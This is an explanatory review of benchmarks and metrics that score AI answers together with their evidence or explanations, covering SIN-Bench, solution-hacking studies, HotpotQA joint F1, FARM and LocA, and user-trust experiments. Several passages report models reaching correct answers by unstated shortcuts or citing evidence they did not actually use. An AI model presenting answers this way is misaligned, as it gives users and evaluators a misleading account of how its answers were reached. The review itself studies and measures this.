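*SIN-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can find evidence in long scientific papers that mix text and figures. It has 490 items in four tasks: finding evidence, judging whether given evidence supports a conclusion, answering questions with evidence, and writing a summary with evidence. The question-answering task, SIN-QA, has 158 items.

An evidence chain is a list of pairs, each with a figure from the paper and a piece of text about it. Three scores compare the model's chain with a reference chain.

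- **Matching:** a language model rates the text for each correctly cited figure from 0 to 3 against the reference text. The score is the average rating divided by 3.
- **Relevance:** this is the F1 of the pairs. A pair counts as correct if its figure is in the reference and its text gets at least 2 out of 3.
- **Logic:** this compares the order of the correctly cited figures with their order in the reference. It is 1 if the order is the same and 0 if it is reversed.

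Suppose the reference has three pairs and a model returns four. Two of the model's pairs cite the right figures in the right order, and their texts are rated 3 and 1. The matching score is (1 + 1/3) / 2 = 0.67. Only one pair counts as correct, so precision is 1/4, recall is 1/3 and relevance is 0.29. The logic score is 1. The overall SIN-QA score is the average of the matching, relevance, logic and answer scores, so with a fully correct answer the model would get 0.74.

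GPT-5 had the best answers of the eight models tested, all from 2025, but Gemini 3 Pro had the best overall score.

| | Answer | Matching | Relevance | Logic | SIN-QA overall | Average of four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.726 | 0.521 | 0.454 | 0.569 | 0.567 | 0.566 |
| GPT-5 | 0.767 | 0.406 | 0.336 | 0.578 | 0.522 | 0.544 |

On SIN-QA, GPT-5 scored 0.041 higher than Gemini 3 Pro on answers but more than 0.11 lower on both matching and relevance, so it scored lower overall. This result depends on the chosen weights, which give the evidence scores three quarters of the total. GPT-5 would have won if the answer had counted for more than about 65%. Gemini 3 Pro also led on finding and judging evidence, while GPT-5 led slightly on summaries.

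The paper concludes that GPT-5 tends to infer answers from what it already knows instead of finding them in the document. That may be true, but the scores don't establish it, because a model could read the right figure, use it and then cite a different one. Researchers would need a perturbation test on the figures to find out.

Models also often missed subtle flaws in evidence. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and a small Qwen model identified every case in which the evidence was plainly irrelevant to the conclusion. When the evidence was nearly right but had a flaw such as a missing premise, their accuracy fell to 21%, 25% and 4%, respectively.

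### Does the score enforce "No Evidence, No Score"?

*SIN-Bench* states a rule called "No Evidence, No Score", but its overall score does not enforce it. That score is the average of one answer score and three evidence scores, so a fully correct answer with no matching evidence gets 1 for the answer, 0 for each evidence score, and 0.25 overall. A wrong answer with a perfect evidence chain can get 0.75. The paper's appendix describes the rule in weaker terms, as one that "bounds" the credit for an answer alone.

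Even 0.25 may be too low. According to the appendix, the logic score is 0 when a model cites too few correct figures for their order to be scored. Under that rule, the weakest model's logic score of 0.485 on the evidence-finding task means that it correctly cited two or more figures on nearly half the questions, although its relevance score was only 0.108. Logic scores on that task also hardly differ between models, ranging from 0.485 to 0.536. One would expect this pattern if questions without a usable order had received 0.5 instead of 0. A correct answer without evidence would then earn 0.375.

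Multiplying each answer score by the average of its evidence scores would turn the overall score into a gated one and enforce the rule.

### Models with the same accuracy

A score for reasoning might distinguish between two models that are equally accurate. Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Filtered Reasoning Score* on nine open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, using six benchmarks.

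1. The model answers each problem 16 times.
2. The researchers rank all its responses on a benchmark by confidence, which they estimate from the probabilities of the least likely words in each response.
3. They keep the most confident 10% and draw 50 of them at random.
4. GPT-4o-mini, which also sees the correct answer, rates each response from 1 to 5 on faithfulness, coherence, usefulness of the steps and factual accuracy.
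5. Each rating becomes (rating − 1) / 4, and the final score is the average.

"Faithfulness" here is a judgement of the text alone: whether it is consistent and free of hidden shortcuts.

Models with equal accuracy can get different reasoning scores. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B both answered 63.6% correctly, but they scored 94.0 and 77.5 out of 100 for reasoning. Across all six benchmarks, the most accurate model, Qwen2.5-7B, ranked seventh for reasoning, and the second least accurate model ranked second.

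These differences are hard to interpret because the accuracy figures cover one response to every problem, while the reasoning scores cover only confident responses, including wrong ones. A model could therefore get a higher reasoning score because its confident answers are more often correct. To address this, Pathak and colleagues compare Phi-4-Reasoning with the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The two models' confident answers were correct about equally often (79.3% and 77.1%), but their reasoning scores were 69.7 and 88.5. Much of that difference came from Phi-4-Reasoning often giving a short solution and then repeating itself at length. The repetition makes a response worse to read, but the solution may still be sound.

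In a blind check with ten annotators and 500 labelled samples, GPT-4o-mini's ratings were within one point of the human ratings 78% of the time, though a one-point margin is fairly loose on a five-point scale.

### Shortcuts in mathematics and science

In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) graded final answers and derivations separately on hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The problems came from competitions and from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions. They looked for "solution hacking", their term for shortcuts that replace the step a problem is meant to test, such as guessing a formula, trying numbers until one fits, or recalling an answer and checking only that it is plausible.

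Three language models voted on whether each solution used such a shortcut, without seeing the correct answer. No model voted on its own solutions. The main measure is a gated score:

- Derivation-adjusted accuracy = correct answers reached without a shortcut / all problems

| Model | Accuracy | Correct answers reached by a shortcut | Derivation-adjusted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |
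| GPT-5.2 | 19.6% | 19.0% | 15.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% | 33.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 23.7% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.5% | 28.8% | 11.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.7% | 23.9% | 34.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |

GPT-5.5 has the highest accuracy, but Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro overtake it once shortcuts earn nothing.

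Some shortcuts still justify their answers. In one example, a model has to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. It takes the sixth root, looks for primes nearby and multiplies candidates until the product matches. Ren and colleagues count this as hacking because it bypasses the number theory that the problem was meant to test. But a number has only one prime factorisation, so a matching product proves that the answer is right, even though the model didn't use the expected method.

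The rates also depend on an imperfect detector. The panel of models agreed with PhD-level experts on 75.4% of 300 labelled solutions. It missed 39% of the shortcuts the experts had found and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. Ren and colleagues conclude that their rates are lower bounds, since misses outnumbered false alarms. But with those error rates, the panel would overstate any true rate below about 30%, and most of the rates in the table are below that. The error rates can't be the same everywhere, though, because the panel flagged only 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, and a 17% false-alarm rate would have produced far more flags.

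Another experiment gives better evidence that models needed the shortcuts. The researchers told three models not to use shortcuts and let them say when they could not solve a problem rigorously. Under the strictest instructions, accuracy on hard problems fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models declined to answer 22.5% of the time. Derivation-adjusted accuracy fell less, from 34.7% to 31.3%, but it should have risen if the models could have properly derived the answers they had reached by shortcuts.

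Counting only false statements, and not omitted proofs, gives a different rate. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) examined 237 solutions to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, written by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 154 solutions with correct answers, 24 (16%) contained a genuine error. In the experiment with stricter instructions, Ren and colleagues found shortcuts behind 5.2% of correct physics answers under the standard prompt. The rates may differ because the two studies used different problems and only some of the same models, but also because a derivation can contain a mistake without taking a shortcut.

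The 16% figure is uncertain. Physicists annotated 174 of the solutions, and two language models reviewed all of them in a separate debate. The two reviews agreed on whether a solution contained an error 79.3% of the time. The lead author settled the disagreements, including the labels for 16 of those 24 solutions.

### Has the gap narrowed in newer models?

*Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 models on 200 olympiad-level problems about inequalities. A solution passed only if the answer was right and four automated judges found no fault in the steps, such as generalising from a single example or leaving a logical gap. Checking the steps too lowered accuracy by up to 65.5 percentage points compared with checking the answer alone. OpenAI's o1 passed on 8.0% of the problems and its successor o3 on about 31%. Some of the drop may come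 from the judges, since a sound solution fails if any of the four wrongly finds a fault, and the judge for calculation errors was right only 71% of the time in a test against human labels.

Later models generally do better. Ren and colleagues found that the share of correct answers reached by a shortcut fell from 44.1% for GPT-4.1 to 19.0% for GPT-5.2, and was 21.0% for GPT-5.5. The small rise may not be real, because the two later models were judged under different rules. GPT-5.2 was on the judging panel, so only two models judged its solutions and both had to agree, while three models judged GPT-5.5's solutions by majority vote.

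To compare versions fairly, the researchers used one outside judge for each family and counted shortcuts in all solutions, right or wrong.

| Family | Versions, oldest to newest | Solutions that used a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 5.1, 5.2, 5.4 | 49.5%, 39.1%, 37.0% |
| Gemini Pro | 2.5, 3, 3.1 | 20.7%, 14.9%, 13.4% |
| Claude Opus | 4.5, 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 | 50.3%, 43.2%, 20.4%, 35.2% |

Each new version of GPT and Gemini used shortcuts less often than the one before. The same was true of Claude Opus until version 4.8, which used them more often than 4.7 and was also less accurate.

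The evidence for the GPT-6 generation is less direct. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes MathArena, a platform that regularly tests new models on mathematics. The team has retired its competition benchmarks, including those for written proofs, because models had become too good at them and might have seen the problems in training. The best models can therefore now often write a full proof for a competition problem as well as find the answer.

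On questions from recent research papers, GPT-6.1 Sol gave the right final answer 90% to 97% of the time, depending on the month. It proved only 35.8% of the theorems in a separate test that requires proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the problems are different and writing Lean is a separate skill. Claude Opus 5.5 gave fewer correct final answers than GPT-6.1 Sol but proved more of the Lean theorems, at 47.2%.

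Newer models are also more open about lacking a proof. In the August 2026 tests, GPT-6 Astra got 13 final answers wrong and presented all 13 as guesses. When Dekoninck and colleagues asked it to prove false statements, it did not claim success in any of 168 attempts. In 77 of them it said that the statement was false, and in the other 91 that it could not find a proof.

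## Do joint scores predict what people gain from an explanation?

Joint F1, the score used to rank systems on HotpotQA's leaderboard, poorly predicts what people gain from an explanation. In a study with 40 participants, people who used the system with the highest joint F1 were the worst at telling right answers from wrong ones. In a larger study, joint F1 was only weakly related to how much people thought the evidence helped them check an answer. Both studies are small, and neither tested joint scores from other benchmarks, such as the product score used in e-ViL.

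User studies also differ in what they count as a gain. Some measure whether people make better decisions or can predict the model's output, while others only record people's opinions of the explanation.

### Silent facts and unused facts

Schuff, Adel and Vu (2020) read through the output of two HotpotQA systems in *F1 is Not Enough!* and found two common faults. The systems often left out of their evidence a sentence they had used for the answer (a "silent fact"), or included one that had no relation to the answer (an "unused fact").

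The response to the Ghanzi question from the first section has both faults, since it left out the sentence containing the answer and included an irrelevant one. Nobody could use this evidence to check the answer, yet the response has a joint F1 of 0.5.

Joint F1 also gives no credit for evidence that exposes a mistake. Suppose the system had answered with the town's area instead of the desert's and returned the sentence about the town as evidence. A user would spot the confusion at once, but joint F1 would be zero because the answer is wrong.

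### How FARM and LocA work

Schuff and colleagues proposed two scores that measure how tightly an answer and its evidence are coupled. Neither needs a reference answer or reference evidence.

FARM, the fact-removal score, is a perturbation test. The evaluator deletes up to *k* of the sentences the system selected, starting with the one the system rated most relevant, and runs the system again. The evaluator then does the same with sentences the system did not select.

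- c_rel = share of answers that change when selected sentences are missing
- c_irr = share of answers that change when other sentences are missing
- FARM(*k*) = c_rel / (1 + c_irr)

LocA, the answer-location score, measures whether the answer appears in the evidence. I is the number of answers inside the selected sentences, O is the number in other sentences, and A is the total number of answers.

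- LocA = I / (A + O)

The baseline in the study was a 2019 system. Deleting up to four selected sentences changed 77.1% of its answers, and deleting up to four others changed 16.4%, so its FARM(4) is 0.771 / 1.164, or 0.66. It took 67.5% of its answers from inside its evidence and 11.6% from outside, so its LocA is 0.675 / 1.116, or 0.60. (The remaining answers were in neither group, partly because some came from article titles.)

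Both scores have loopholes. A system whose answer changed no matter which sentences were deleted would still get a FARM of 0.5. A system can get a LocA close to 1 by returning every sentence it was given. FARM also has the problem with backups described earlier, because an answer can stay the same after a deletion if another sentence supports it. Since neither formula contains the true answer, a system that is always wrong could get perfect scores on both. FARM and LocA are therefore not joint scores, and an evaluator would still need to report accuracy too.

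### Forty people judge the answers

The researchers built two systems that couple the answer and the evidence more tightly. Select & Forget chooses its evidence, then erases all other sentences before it answers. The other system keeps the baseline's design but adds a penalty during training, which depends on whether the answer is correct and whether the evidence matches the reference. A correct answer with the reference evidence gets no penalty, and a correct answer with different evidence gets the largest. The researchers set the penalties based on how many answers ended up inside the evidence, which is close to what LocA measures, so this system's better LocA is partly a result of tuning.

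Each of the 40 participants saw 25 questions, with answers and evidence from one of these three systems or from the annotators, and judged whether each answer was correct. The researchers discarded 12.1% of the responses because the participant already knew the answer or had taken an implausibly short or long time. The lower half of the table gives changes from the baseline, in percentage points of all judgements.

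| | Baseline | Training penalty | Select & Forget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint F1 | 52.5% | 49.7% | 50.7% |
| LocA | 60.5% | 67.9% | 70.6% |
| FARM(4) | 66.2% | 73.3% | 75.5% |
| Correct judgements | | +10.8 | +9.2 |
| Wrong answers accepted | | −6.4 | −9.3 |
| Right answers rejected | | −4.4 | +0.1 |

The last row follows from the two above it, since every mistaken judgement either accepts a wrong answer or rejects a right one.

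Joint F1 ranks the three systems in the opposite order to users' success at judging answers. One reason is that the system with the training penalty returned more sentences than the baseline, which raised the recall of its evidence from 85.3% to 93.3% but lowered the precision from 78.0% to 66.8%. The extra sentences reduced its joint F1, but users apparently coped with them and more often had the sentence they needed. Select & Forget had a lower joint F1 than the baseline because its answers were less accurate across the 7,405 questions used to calculate the score. Among the answers that participants judged, though, more of Select & Forget's were right than the baseline's. Its users therefore had fewer wrong answers to accept, which may account for part of the drop in the table.

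LocA and FARM(4) rank the systems correctly by how often users accepted wrong answers, which is the more dangerous mistake in a field such as medicine. They do less well at ranking them by how often users rejected right answers. Both scores put Select & Forget first, although its users rejected as many right answers as the baseline's users did, and users of the other system judged slightly more answers correctly.

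Three systems are too few to validate any score. They can be ranked in only six ways, so a meaningless score has a one in six chance of matching a given ranking and the same chance of reversing it. Schuff and colleagues compared 19 automatic scores with ten measures of user behaviour. Of the 190 pairs of rankings, 62 match perfectly or are perfectly reversed, which is about a third, as expected by chance. FARM's ranking also depends on the number of deletions, *k*. With one deletion it matches the ranking by correct judgements, and with four it matches the ranking by wrong answers accepted. The systems also gave different answers to the 25 questions, and some wrong answers may have been easier to spot regardless of the evidence.

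The study is therefore a useful warning about joint F1, but weak evidence that FARM or LocA would pick the best system elsewhere.

### Ratings of fifteen systems

In the later study that included the Ghanzi example, Schuff and colleagues tested ten real systems from the HotpotQA leaderboard and five synthetic ones. Seventy-five crowdworkers took part, five per system, and each read 25 questions from a pool of 100. They rated on a seven-point scale whether the explanation helped them decide if the answer was correct and whether it helped them understand how the system had reached it. At the end, they filled in a usability questionnaire about the system as a whole.

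The researchers made the synthetic systems by combining reference or random answers with different kinds of evidence. The first four rows of the table show the extreme cases of a four-way classification that counts an explanation as good if it agrees with the reference.

| Answers | Evidence | Joint F1 | Helps decide (1–7) | Helps understand (1–7) | Usability (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | Reference | 1.00 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 83.3 |
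| Reference | Random | 0.00 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 15.8 |
| Random | Reference | 0.02 | 5.4 | 2.1 | 20.8 |
| Random | Random | 0.00 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 23.3 |
| Reference | All sentences | 0.12 | 5.6 | 5.0 | 85.8 |

Joint F1 matches how usable people found the first four systems. People found a system nearly useless if either its answers or its evidence were random, and correct answers did not make up for irrelevant evidence. This somewhat supports multiplying answer quality and evidence quality instead of averaging them.

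In the column on deciding, however, people found the reference evidence almost as helpful when the answer was random as when it was right, presumably because it showed them that the answer was wrong. Any score gated by the answer gives this evidence no credit when the answer is wrong. The scores also fail in the last row. That system returned about 41 sentences per question, which made its precision very low, but people rated it as slightly more usable than the system with the ideal evidence.

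Across the systems, most of the rank correlations between automatic scores and human ratings were below 0.5. This is consistent with earlier work on free-text explanations. When *e-ViL* compared ten automatic measures of text quality with human ratings, the best measure had an average correlation of only 0.29.

The synthetic systems are so extreme that including them can make a score look better at telling real systems apart than it is. Among the nine real systems with an official joint F1, the published averages give joint F1 a rank correlation of about 0.61 with usability, 0.26 with helping people understand the answer, and −0.20 with helping them decide whether it is correct. Joint F1 therefore seems to track how much people like a system overall, but not how well its evidence lets them check an answer. The negative figure is unreliable because the nine systems' average ratings for helping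 people decide all lie between 5.6 and 6.3, and each average comes from only five people.

### Which scores group with human ratings?

Schuff and colleagues also ran a factor analysis, which sorts measures into groups that tend to rise and fall together, and found four groups. A measure's loading is its correlation with the group's common factor.

- The scores for answers, together with people's ratings of whether the answers were correct.
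- The scores for evidence, together with joint exact match (loading 0.58) and joint F1 (0.55).
- All the human ratings of explanations and usability (0.63 to 0.79), together with joint recall (0.64), LocA (0.56) and joint precision (0.53). Completion time also belongs here, but only weakly.
- The two measures of the evidence's length.

Scores for answers thus do measure something that people notice. Oddly, joint F1 shares no factor with any human rating, although joint precision and joint recall, from which it is calculated, do. The published table lists each measure under only one factor, so joint F1 may be related to the human ratings almost as closely as to the evidence scores. The number of factors is also debatable, because only four of the 14 methods for choosing it favoured four factors, though no other number had more support.

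One LocA result looks like a technical fault. S2G-large has a LocA of 0.12, the same as the synthetic system that pairs random answers with reference evidence. But S2G-large has an answer F1 of 0.80 and an evidence F1 of 0.88, so most of its answers should appear in its evidence. Its usability rating was also the third highest overall. The researchers did not have the positions of the leaderboard systems' answers, so they had to search for each answer's text in the evidence. This search might have failed for S2G-large because of a difference in how it writes answers. If so, LocA could be more strongly related to the human ratings than the study found.

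### Goodhart's law on the leaderboard

A score can also stop being a good measure once people compete on it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. On HotpotQA, a developer could raise joint F1 by learning which sentences the annotators tended to mark, without making the evidence any more useful to a reader.

Schuff and colleagues looked for this effect by sorting the systems by submission date and recalculating the correlations within a 12-month moving window. The correlations between joint F1 and the human ratings fell from moderate and positive to low, and some became negative. The researchers conclude that joint F1 lost validity over time and suggest that ranking systems by several scores might have slowed the decline.

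Goodhart's law predicts this decline, but it may have a simpler cause. The ten real systems span about three years, so each window contains only a few, and one unusual system can change a correlation a lot. Later systems also tend to have similar scores near the top of a leaderboard. Five of the nine real systems have a joint F1 between 0.71 and 0.77. When systems' scores hardly differ, their ranking is partly luck, so the score's correlation with anything else falls even if the score is as valid as before.

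### Right and wrong answers with good and bad explanations

Leaderboard systems differ in many ways at once, so researchers need to set the model's accuracy and the explanation's quality independently to learn how each cell of the four-way table affects people.

Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, did this for whole classifiers meant to recognise offensive tweets. One was 97% accurate, another 76%, and a third only 3%, because the researchers had trained it on reversed labels. Each came with faithful explanations, random ones or none. The faithful explanations highlighted four words that were decisive for the classifier, and the random ones highlighted any four words.

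The analysis covers 286 participants, each of whom saw one of the nine combinations. They labelled 15 tweets alone, then labelled the same tweets again while seeing the classifier's verdicts. The table shows their average trust on a five-point questionnaire. The figures in brackets show how often participants switched to the classifier's verdict when their first label was correct and the verdict was wrong.

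| Classifier's accuracy | Faithful highlights | Random highlights | No highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2.7 (36%) | 2.7 (17%) | 3.0 (6%) |
| 76% | 2.6 (12%) | 2.2 (13%) | 2.6 (11%) |
| 3% | 1.9 (7%) | 2.0 (7%) | 2.0 (9%) |

Accuracy affected reported trust more than the explanations did. Trust was 0.7 to 1.0 points lower for the worst classifier than for the best. The largest effect of an explanation was at 76% accuracy, where random highlights lowered trust by 0.4 points, about 0.8 standard deviations. Faithful highlights never raised reported trust, even in the bad classifier. However, people can read a tweet for themselves, so they can easily notice when a classifier is nearly always wrong.

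With the best classifier, people shown faithful highlights reported less trust than people shown no highlights, but they followed the classifier's mistakes six times as often (36% compared with 6%). This comparison is based on very few decisions. The classifier made at most one mistake in each set of tweets, and each group had about 32 people, so 36% is roughly 11 people and 6% is two. Papenmeier and colleagues call the behavioural measure ambiguous and say it needs validation.

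Other experiments examined individual answers, and several focused on correct answers with bad explanations. In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues, 2023), 136 people identified bird species with an AI's help. Some of the explanations were deliberately wrong or did not fit the picture. Wrong explanations made people less accurate, particularly those who were not bird experts.

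In *Don't Be Fooled* (2025), Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues had 160 people classify architectural styles with the help of an AI that explained its advice in words. When correct advice came with an incorrect explanation, people picked up the faulty reasoning and did worse, both with the AI and later when they classified buildings alone. Cabitza and others found a similar result in an experiment with logic puzzles.

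These results support joint assessment, because the advice would have counted as a success if scored on accuracy alone. They also give some support to gated scores, but they don't show that a correct answer with a bad explanation is as bad as a wrong answer. The explanations in these experiments were wrong about birds, buildings or puzzles. An explanation can be right about birds and still misdescribe the model, so the experiments provide little evidence about the effects of unfaithful explanations.

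When the answer is wrong, as in the lower row of the table, an explanation may make the mistake more convincing. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared advice with and without explanations written in ordinary language. When the advice was right, explanations raised the share of people who followed it from 69.9% to 74.6%. When it was wrong, 40.0% of people overrode it correctly without explanations and 37.7% did with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study found no sign that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

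If we take both figures at face value, these explanations would add 0.9 × 4.7 − 0.1 × 2.3, or about 4 percentage points, to the share of correct decisions when the model's advice is right 90% of the time. They would add about 1 point when it is right half the time, and would lower the share when it is right less than about 33% of the time. The same explanations therefore help more when the model is more accurate. A score that multiplies accuracy by explanation quality also has this property, but the data don't suggest that this formula is right.

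### How faithful does an explanation need to be?

A joint score usually treats equal gains in explanation quality as equally valuable at a given level of accuracy. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such gains help people equally. They invented a task in which neither expertise nor intuition would help. Each item was a jagged line with a hidden peak or valley, and a simulated AI classified the line by which one it contained. A heatmap showed which part of the line the AI had used, but not whether it had detected a peak or a valley.

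The researchers shifted the highlighted region so that it overlapped the true one by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Each of 200 participants saw one level of overlap, practised on 20 lines with feedback and then predicted the AI's decision on 20 more, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Overlap with the true region | Correct predictions | People who could name the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
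| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Reducing the overlap from 100% to 70% lowered people's accuracy by 14.6 percentage points, an effect of about 0.76 standard deviations. Reducing it further to 55% made no meaningful difference, since people were already close to guessing. The result for 85% is unclear, because the loss compared with a perfect explanation could be anywhere between 0 and 15 points.

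The averages don't show the split between participants. With perfect heatmaps, 23 of 51 participants predicted at least 80% of the decisions, while many others stayed near chance. At 70% overlap and below, nobody got above 75%. Less faithful explanations mainly reduced the number of people who worked out the rule. So in this task, raising faithfulness from 55% to 70% would improve a joint score but help almost nobody, and even a perfect joint score would leave many people near chance.

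The study had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether a poor heatmap is worse than none. The simulated AI was also always right, so the study didn't test the lower row of the four-way table. Baer and colleagues propose an experiment that varies both kinds of correctness to see whether people notice a flawed rule when the explanation reveals it.

### Can several metrics together predict ratings?

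Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) found little sign that combining metrics predicts what people value in an explanation better than a single metric does. Their study, *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, looked at explanations that describe how an input would have to change for the model to give a different output. They generated these for models that classify mushrooms as edible or poisonous, estimate obesity levels and detect heart disease. They had 167 people rate 85 of the explanations on five questions, with about 24 people rating each one, and calculated seven standard metrics, such as how many features the explanation changes and how closely the altered case resembles real ones.

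Across all 85 explanations, only the trust score was significantly correlated with the average rating. This metric compares the altered case's distance from examples of its new class with its distance from examples of other classes. Its correlation of 0.31 accounts for about 9% of the variation in ratings. The other six metrics had correlations between -0.1 and 0.1.

Several metrics had clear correlations within one dataset that disappeared or changed direction in another. Liedeker and colleagues infer that people wanted small changes for mushrooms and more comprehensive ones for obesity. But participants gave 1 for the best explanations and 4 for the worst, and the paper does not mention reversing the numbers before calculating the correlations. If nobody reversed them, people preferred more comprehensive changes for mushrooms and small ones for obesity, and explanations with higher trust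 scores had worse ratings.

The researchers then tried all 127 combinations of the seven metrics with five kinds of prediction model. They measured success by R² on explanations the prediction model had not seen. A negative R² means the predictions were worse than giving every explanation the average rating. The average R² was −1.25 for linear regression and −0.47 for random forests, the best method. In the case they describe in most detail, satisfaction with the heart-disease explanations, the best combination used three metrics and reached 0.33, and adding more metrics made the predictions worse.

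The study could have missed moderate relationships between the metrics and people's views, because each dataset has only 25 or 30 explanations, too few to fit seven metrics reliably. The raters also often disagreed, which limits how well any metric could match their ratings. But a combination of metrics that closely matched people's views should have shown up, and none did. A benchmark designer who averages several such metrics therefore has no good reason to assume that the result measures what users value.

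### Liking an explanation and deciding better with it

Even a score that predicted ratings perfectly might not predict better decisions. In the heatmap experiment, 40% of the people who saw the 70% version agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although as a group they could barely predict what it would do. Ratings and predictions were correlated mainly among people who saw perfect heatmaps, and even then only at 0.28 to 0.43.

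People can also prefer the less useful of two systems. Schuff and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Buçinca and others in which participants trusted one decision aid more and rated it as more helpful, but performed significantly better with the other. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) tested explanations for a language model's answers and found that people who trusted the AI more did worse at the task. The explanations always supported the AI's answer, even when it was wrong, so people who trusted the AI had little protection against its mistakes.

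The same study found that people rate an explanation as better and more helpful when the answer it supports is correct, so these ratings partly reflect the quality of the answer. Liedeker and colleagues' data show a similar pattern. One of their five questions asked whether the model's prediction was accurate and the other four asked about the explanation, yet a single dimension accounted for 74% of the variation in responses to all five.

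This makes it easy to overrate a joint score. If a designer multiplied accuracy by a random number instead of a real measure of explanation quality, the product would still tend to agree with people's ratings of the explanations, because both are higher when the answer is right. A fairer test would compare the score with people's decisions, or at least with their ratings for right and wrong answers separately. With a gated score, the second comparison is impossible for wrong answers because they all score zero, including those whose explanations would have helped someone notice the mistake.

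## How should the two results be reported?

The best format depends on the decision readers have to make. Evaluators can report the two results as a joint score, separate scores, a four-way table, or a trade-off curve, which plots one result against the other for a range of models.

| Format | What it preserves | What it hides | Decision it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Joint score** | An order from best to worst | Which quality is weak | Ranking many systems, if readers accept the formula |
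| **Two separate scores** | The average level of each quality | How often a correct answer comes with a good explanation | Comparing explanation methods on one frozen model |
| **Four-way table** | How often each combination occurs | Differences within a cell | Auditing one model |
| **Trade-off curve** | How much of one quality a gain in the other costs | Individual items, and anything not on the axes | Choosing one of several models to deploy |

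The table is usually the safest of these to publish, because readers can calculate accuracy, the conditional score and the gated score from it. They can't recover the table from a joint score. Schuff and colleagues point out that a joint score can rise when both qualities improve, or when one improves and the other gets worse.

The counts in a four-way table depend on the cut-off for a good explanation, so evaluators can publish the table at several cut-offs to show whether their conclusion changes.

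### Pareto dominance

People choosing a model can often reject some candidates before deciding how much each measure matters. One model Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The models that no other model dominates form the Pareto frontier. Here are three invented models.

| Model | Accuracy | Faithfulness | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| **X** | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
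| **Y** | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| **Z** | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.58 |

Y beats Z on both measures, so a buyer can discard Z without choosing any weights. X is 7 points more accurate than Y, but Y is 20 points more faithful, so choosing between them requires weights, which can't be determined from the scores. On a weighted average, X scores higher if accuracy counts for more than 0.20 / 0.27, or about 74%, of the total.

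The product puts Z second and X last, which is misleading. On these measures, there is no reason to choose Z over Y, but someone who cares mostly about accuracy would choose X. Schuff and colleagues propose leaderboards that rank systems by successive Pareto fronts, which would put X and Y in joint first place and Z below them.

The report also needs a rule for models that tie on one measure. Shan, Ai and Ren (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards*, discard a model only if another is better on every measure. Suppose a fourth model matches Y's accuracy of 0.85 but has a faithfulness of only 0.75. Their rule keeps this model because Y is no more accurate, although the usual definition would remove it because Y is equally accurate and more faithful. They argue that a user who cares only about accuracy has no performance reason to prefer Y, and might choose the other model because it is cheaper.

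Apparent dominance can also result from sampling error. If Y and Z were each tested on a separate set of 500 items, the 95% interval for Y's two-point lead in accuracy would run from about −2.5 to +6.5 points. Shan and colleagues address this problem for leaderboards where people vote for the better of two responses. Their algorithm estimates how often each model would beat a random opponent on each measure. It keeps collecting votes on the undecided models and rejects a model only when another's lead on every measure is too large to attribute to chance. They tested it on measures such as coding and mathematics, not on explanations.

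Adding measures makes dominance rarer. If Z's explanations were the most plausible of the three, Z would return to the frontier.

### A real trade-off curve

OpenAI researchers have published a trade-off curve for language models. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models on Python code while forcing most of the weights (the strengths of the connections between neurons) to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron therefore had few connections, which should make its role easier to trace.

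One axis of their plot shows capability, measured by pretraining loss, which is the model's error in predicting the next piece of text. The other shows the size of the model's circuits, which are the small parts of the network that can each do one task alone. They measured circuit size in three steps.

1. They wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark.
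2. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest set of nodes that could do the task with a loss of 0.15 while every other node stayed fixed at its average value.
3. They counted the connections within each circuit and took the geometric mean over the tasks.

The circuit for closing strings in one model has only 12 nodes and 9 connections.

When Gao and colleagues made a model of fixed size sparser, its circuits shrank but its predictions got worse. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights had both smaller circuits and better predictions. At similar pretraining loss, a sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than a dense model's.

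The plot does not show that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable capability. Gao and colleagues also had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review published a year later, still describes this as a challenge.

### Are smaller circuits better explanations?

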